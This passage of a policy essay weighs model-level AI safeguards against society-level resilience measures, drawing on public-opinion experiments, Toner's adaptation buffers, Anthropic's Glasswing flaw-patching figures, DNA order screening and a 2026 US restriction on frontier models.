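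Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation. Nobody can yet calculate an equivalent share for AI, because there are no reliable totals for what the leading developers or the American government spend on model safeguards.

Such a share could also mislead, because most society-level measures don't appear in any AI budget. Bank fraud teams and office spam filters reduce AI-assisted crime, but they existed before chatbots and are funded under other labels. Counting only money labelled "AI" makes society-level measures look more neglected than they are. It would be better to ask whether these older budgets are growing as fast as the harm that AI adds.

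### Expert time

According to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), AI safety scholars tend to study how to make a risk less likely and what the leading developers do about it. Several projects grade those developers' safety practices, but far fewer examine the companies that turn models into agents and sell them.

Scholars and politicians seem drawn to the training of leading models partly because a few decisions there might control a great deal. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of computing power, which comes from a small number of suppliers, so a government can find out who is doing it and could cut them off. Adapting a finished model for customers doesn't need such resources.

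Whether work on model safeguards takes people away from resilience depends on what else those people could do. A researcher who studies the inner workings of language models would not be much use on a bank's fraud desk, but a security specialist paid to attack chatbots could test a hospital's network instead. Kapoor and Narayanan want this kind of testing for schools, hospitals and power grids that can't do it themselves. Diversion is therefore most likely among computer security experts. Somebody could measure it by tracing where the specialists now working on model safeguards worked before, and whether their old employers managed to replace them.

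Research agendas provide weaker evidence. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper et al., Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has a chapter on resilience, which shows that experts on models accept resilience as part of their field, but not how much time they spend on it.

Some work on models also helps the people who defend against them. Bernardi and colleagues see the two approaches as complements. They recommend staged release, in which a developer expands access to a model step by step, because it gives society time to adapt. They also want developers to test models before release and share the results, so that others know what to prepare for. As an example of early preparation, they cite two American research agencies that invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely.

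Kapoor and Narayanan also value evaluations before release because, if done well, they could give defenders time to prepare. An hour spent testing a model can then improve resilience more than an hour spent on resilience directly, but only if the company shares the results with defenders and they have the staff to act on them.

### Legislative attention

Bernardi and colleagues observed in 2024 that much of the effort to address risks from relatively modest AI systems already went to adaptation. They found the emphasis on changing models mainly in work on more advanced systems.

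Laws against sexual deepfakes and fraud fit this description, since most of them target abusers, platforms or banks rather than models. Legislators began to ban nudify tools more recently. There is little sign that attention to models has crowded out other laws on these harms.

The evidence from international politics in 2023 is more mixed. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction received wide publicity that spring, but President Biden's executive order on AI in October still dealt with fraud, bias, privacy and job losses. When Britain held an international summit on AI safety the next month, however, three of its four round tables on risk concerned extreme dangers. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so giving one to a subject leaves fewer for others. The organisers argued that other international and national bodies were better places to discuss everyday harms, which is reasonable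 if those bodies then did so.

Kapoor and Narayanan give another reason to doubt that model fixes take resources from social measures in the United States, though they don't present it as one. They complain that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on proposals that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Several of these proposals concern developers and their models. If they have stalled too, they can't be what is using up legislators' time. The more likely problem is that Congress passes few AI laws of any kind.

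### Public concern

The best experiments on diversion are about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity makes people care less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

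Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. As expected, the existential headlines raised the capability rating for existential risk, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table compares the ratings of immediate harms from participants who saw these headlines with those from the control group.

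| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness, scale of 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 in the first study was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it goes against the diversion claim. The only result that supports the claim, the −0.42, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. That study's published figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, but it had no British participants, so an effect limited to Britain remains possible.

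In all groups of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reached a compatible conclusion. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, which gives them a professional interest in which messages work, but also a reason to want accurate results.

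The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as proof that the claim of distraction is untrue. That goes too far, because participants can rate two dangers as equally serious, but a government can't spend the same money on both. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

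Hoes and Gilardi also compared distant dangers with present ones, which is a different distinction, since the choice between model-level fixes and society-level measures arises for both. Someone who worries only about present harms may still want a model-level fix, such as having Grok refuse requests to undress people. To test the diversion claim directly, researchers could tell one group about a successful model safeguard against fraud, tell another group nothing, and ask both how much they would spend on bank checks. The first group might offer less if they think the safeguard has solved the problem.

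### Neglect can have other causes

Society-level measures seem to get too little effort, as the weak computer security of many schools and hospitals suggests. But a neglected measure may have lost its funding to something else, or it may never have had a chance of being funded.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the related complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms. It covers whether each supposed effect of this talk occurred, whether the talk caused it, and whether the effect drew attention away from anything. In the case of hype, investment in AI and talk of existential risk did increase together, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. Even if the talk had increased investment, that would not by itself mean less work on current harms.

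Resilience faces many other obstacles. Simons and colleagues repeat an argument from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that its benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation has enough reason to pay for it. For example, a town that trains its staff to recognise phishing also protects its suppliers, who pay nothing towards the training. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the damage, so social measures can be slow even when they don't compete with research on AI models.

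Better evidence of diversion could come from the records of a funder with a fixed budget for AI safety. They would show whether projects on resilience narrowly lost to projects on models, or whether hardly anyone had applied to work on resilience. If resilience projects narrowly lost, cutting grants for model work would free money for them. If hardly anyone had applied, the money couldn't be used well until somebody trained people and designed projects.

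### When "society" is the excuse

Focusing on social causes can also draw attention away from model fixes. If everyone blames deepfakes on misogyny, poor schooling and weak policing, the company that runs the image generator may avoid making a cheap and obvious fix. Simons and colleagues warn that technology companies have used the word "resilience" in publicity for their philanthropy and in arguments against regulation. One objection to talk of resilience is that it presents AI's spread as inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust.

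Grok is the clearest case in which this excuse would have done harm, because more lessons about consent could not have replaced the refusals that its competitors had already built in. Voice-cloning tools that only ask users to tick a box are similar. A good test of the excuse in both cases is whether a comparable company has already made the fix without ruining its product. The excuse holds for phishing emails, because no developer has found such a fix.

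A company can also misuse the capability framing, so neither framing is reliably hard on business. If a model that passes a safety test counts as safe, its developer can treat everything that happens afterwards as somebody else's problem. The social framing can put pressure on business too, because the conditions around a model often include other companies with something to fix, as Meta's income from scam advertisements shows.

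Simons and colleagues propose a way to measure companies' part in resilience by adapting a framework that Gandhi and colleagues designed for countries to firms that deploy AI agents. A firm adds to society's vulnerability as more people and essential services depend on its agents. It can help others cope by giving customers monitoring tools that show when an agent has gone wrong, and help them adapt by publishing what it learns from failures. Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft's public documents, which are easy to obtain but show only what Microsoft says it does. An assessor would also need to know how often customers turn the monitoring tools on.

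The national version also has data problems. For their Australian trial, Gandhi and colleagues could not find a cybersecurity index detailed enough to use. They suggest estimating the supply of security professionals from the number of people registered on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although many programmers know little about security. Much of their other data came from international rankings, in which a country can rise just because others have got worse.

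Even a crude measure would help test the diversion claim if researchers repeated it every year in many countries. They could then compare countries that set up institutes for testing models with similar countries that did not, and see where preparation for cyberattacks and fraud improved faster. Governments that worry about AI may do more model testing and more preparation, so researchers would have to look at how preparation changed after each institute opened, not just at which countries are better prepared.

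## Does the answer change for catastrophic misuse?

Banks see so many scams that they can learn from the ones that succeed. If a new warning stops only half of the scams, losses still fall, and the bank can try a better warning next month. But a pandemic or a long nationwide blackout might do so much damage that the lessons learned would hardly make up for it.

Imperfect safeguards are therefore more worrying when the harm is catastrophic. A safeguard that stops 99 percent of attempts would prevent 990,000 of a million scams, but there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 serious attempts to start a pandemic got through. A second safeguard that also stops 99 percent, and fails independently of the first, would cut that chance to about 1 percent. If only five people ever tried, the first safeguard alone would leave a 5 percent chance. Extra layers of defence and fewer capable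 attackers both greatly reduce the risk, but this arithmetic doesn't show whether the layers should be in the model or outside it.

### Derek Thompson against Kapoor and Narayanan

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about whether such dangers justify unusual government powers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he praises their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and agrees that the economic evidence fits it so far. New technologies normally set off a race between attack and defence, such as viruses against antivirus software, and the two sides reach a new balance. But AI might break this pattern if it learns to improve itself. Thompson cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60 percent chance of this by 2028. Dangerous abilities could then appear faster than laws and defences could adapt.

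In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to Derek Thompson's view that AI develops dangerous abilities its developers don't foresee, and that this could justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They complain that he leaves the actual limits vague. They define a government intervention as more extraordinary the more it relies on predicted harms, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

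Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue against *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep a dangerous capability in few hands. It relies on a single chokepoint, which for nuclear weapons is enriched uranium, a material that is hard to do without. AI has no such material, and many organisations know the core techniques. Kapoor and Narayanan think that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To widen that gap, a government would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit access to hosted ones, and it would have to keep tightening the rules as training became cheaper. One technical breakthrough could then defeat these controls and leave a country with few other defences.

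This is a strong argument against making nonproliferation the permanent main defence. It is much weaker against a short delay, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept might help. Their example of computer worms also applies less well to catastrophes. Software companies learned from the damage worms caused, but an engineered pandemic would be too harmful a way to learn, so defenders would have to prepare in advance.

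### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

Toner's objection starts from two trends in cost. Training the best model costs more each year, but matching any given level of ability costs less. A government can find out who is building the most advanced models by watching a few enormous computing centres. But to stop anybody from getting help with smallpox, it has to control a fixed level of ability, which may need a world-class computing cluster at first and only a powerful home computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb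 needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land was a suspect because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back a release, and researchers can start it earlier by predicting dangerous capabilities.

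The delay is useful only if defenders work during it. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to strengthen their computer systems, and attackers will get a new hacking tool in 6. If the hospitals start now, they will be exposed for 6 months. A restriction that delays the tool by another 3 months would reduce that to 3. But if the hospitals wait until the tool is available, they will be exposed for 12 months with or without the restriction.

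Toner admits that the buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several dangers arrive together. New techniques could make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without warning. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### More flaws found than fixed

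Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best test of the idea so far. On 7 April 2026, the company began giving selected partners access to its Mythos model so that they could find weaknesses in important software before attackers did (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It publishes the results of this open-source work on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

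| Open-source flaws found with Claude models, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including unreviewed reports | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Only about 12 percent of the reported flaws had a known patch. The security company VulnCheck counts fewer fixes, 217, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen attributes the difference to VulnCheck counting the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every patch released after a report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

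These figures show a shortage of people to check flaws as well as to repair them. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the pace. The company has partly got round this by sending maintainers unreviewed reports, often at their request, which moves the checking to people who are already busy. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

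The share of patched flaws will probably rise, because many of the reports are recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between early September and early November. But even if maintainers made all 629 patches in the seven months after Glasswing began, they patched only about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 reported flaws would take more than four years to patch. Some of those reports will prove harmless or mistaken, but new ones keep arriving.

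The AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months. If that applies to the version of Mythos that Anthropic had in April, open models matched its hacking abilities between August and November. Three more months of delay would have allowed about 270 more patches at the same pace. Doubling the pace from the start would have produced 629 more without any added delay. Funding maintainers therefore looks better than extending the restriction, if the money can buy that much extra work.

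Companies with their own security staff seem to have used the time better. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both are success stories from a partner programme, so they don't show how the average company did. A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study the patch to learn what it repairs, as the Firefox experiment showed.

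VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is reassuring about the damage so far, but the count doesn't show why the number is so low. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired the important ones in time.

### Biological weapons and DNA orders

Limits on models are easier to justify in biology than in hacking, because fewer honest people need the dangerous help. Programmers look for software flaws every day, but hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily. The few who do could apply for verified access. Filtering the training data may also work better in biology, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiment suggested. Hacking skill overlaps so much with ordinary programming that removing it would probably make the model much worse at programming.

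Anderljung and Hazell's condition on severity implies that a severe enough harm can also justify refusing many honest users. Suppose that one in 10 million people who ask about a laboratory method wants to start a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion. If refusing that person lowers the chance of the pandemic by 1 in 1,000, the refusal is worth $1 billion, or $100 for each person who asked. Refusing everybody then makes sense if it costs each honest user less than $100. But if the refusal lowers the chance by only 1 in 100,000, it is worth $1 per person.

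Rough numbers were enough to reach a verdict on sexual deepfakes, but the verdict on pandemics can depend on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that forecasters' estimates of AI's catastrophic risks differ by orders of magnitude and are based on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. They prefer policies that still help if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

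Screening orders for synthetic DNA meets that standard. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This can stop an attacker whether they got their information from an open-weight model, a closed one or a library. Kapoor and Narayanan also stress that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so someone could intervene at several later steps.

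As with chatbots, an attacker can look for the company with the laxest checks. Screening may also miss a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the list. The two measures therefore work best together, with the model refusing to advise people on getting round the checks and screening also catching those who didn't need the model's help. Screening deserves public money more than model refusals do, because it would be worth having even if AI added nothing to the danger. Toner would add vaccines that work against many viruses, stocks of protective equipment and faster detection of outbreaks, all of which would also help in a natural pandemic.

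### Washington restricts the models

In June 2026 the American government went further than delaying a release, starting with a mixed approach. President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create compulsory licences.

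Much of the order, however, concerned society-level measures. Officials were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities improve their defences, and to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. The clearinghouse could reduce the duplicate and mistaken reports that waste maintainers' time. But officials were only asked to look for spare money in existing grant programmes, and that money was for detecting flaws, although repairing them needed at least as much help.

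Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models four days later.

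The directive fits the capability framing almost entirely, because it treated access to the models as the danger and changed nothing about attackers or their targets. It also had all three features that Kapoor and Narayanan use to identify an extraordinary intervention. The legal scholar Rozenshtein describes it as a letter that contained no standards and relied on disputed technical facts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he also wanted outside assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions.

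The ban made little sense as an adaptation buffer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it covered security specialists in allied countries. The shutdown then took the two models away from American defenders too, while attackers could still use other models. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes Chinese open-weight models as at or near the frontier and reports that they made up roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. That figure covers only one service and doesn't measure hacking ability, but it shows that many people already have alternatives.

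After the ban ended, the controls continued in a less visible form. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the new framework voluntary in name only, and *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, describes an improvised licensing regime. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government had not published the framework by mid-October. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials use their early access to warn hospitals and software maintainers, or only to decide what a company may release.

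Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that keeping models from bad actors may divert money and political effort from computer security. The June order is mild evidence against this, since the same worry about models led to its plans for defence. But a ban takes effect in a day, while a hospital may need months to replace its old computers, so a government can easily announce both measures and complete only the ban.

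### What tips the balance

Four features of a harm change how much a limit on models is worth.

| Feature | A limit is worth more when | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | One success would be intolerable | Varies from a stolen mailbox to a failed power grid | Could kill millions |
| Reversibility | Victims can't recover what they lost | Often possible to restore systems, but not to recover stolen secrets | Nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads |
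| Capable actors | Few developers have the ability, and none releases it openly | Many, with open models months behind | Depends on whether open developers filter their data |
| Time defences need | Defenders can finish important work during the delay | Days for an urgent patch, years for the present backlog | Months for wider screening, years for new vaccines |

Society should be willing to give up more for a limit when the harm is severe or hard to reverse, but what the limit achieves depends on how many actors have the capability and how much time defences need. Even a terrible harm therefore doesn't justify every restriction. If ten developers already offer the same dangerous ability, stopping one of them prevents very little.

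When defences take years to build, a government can overvalue a short delay or dismiss it as useless. Three months is a small part of a four-year job, but it is better used for work that can be finished in that time, such as patching the flaws that would let an attacker into hospitals and power stations. A government that restricts a model should name that work and the people responsible for it on the day the restriction begins, and let defenders keep using the model in the meantime.
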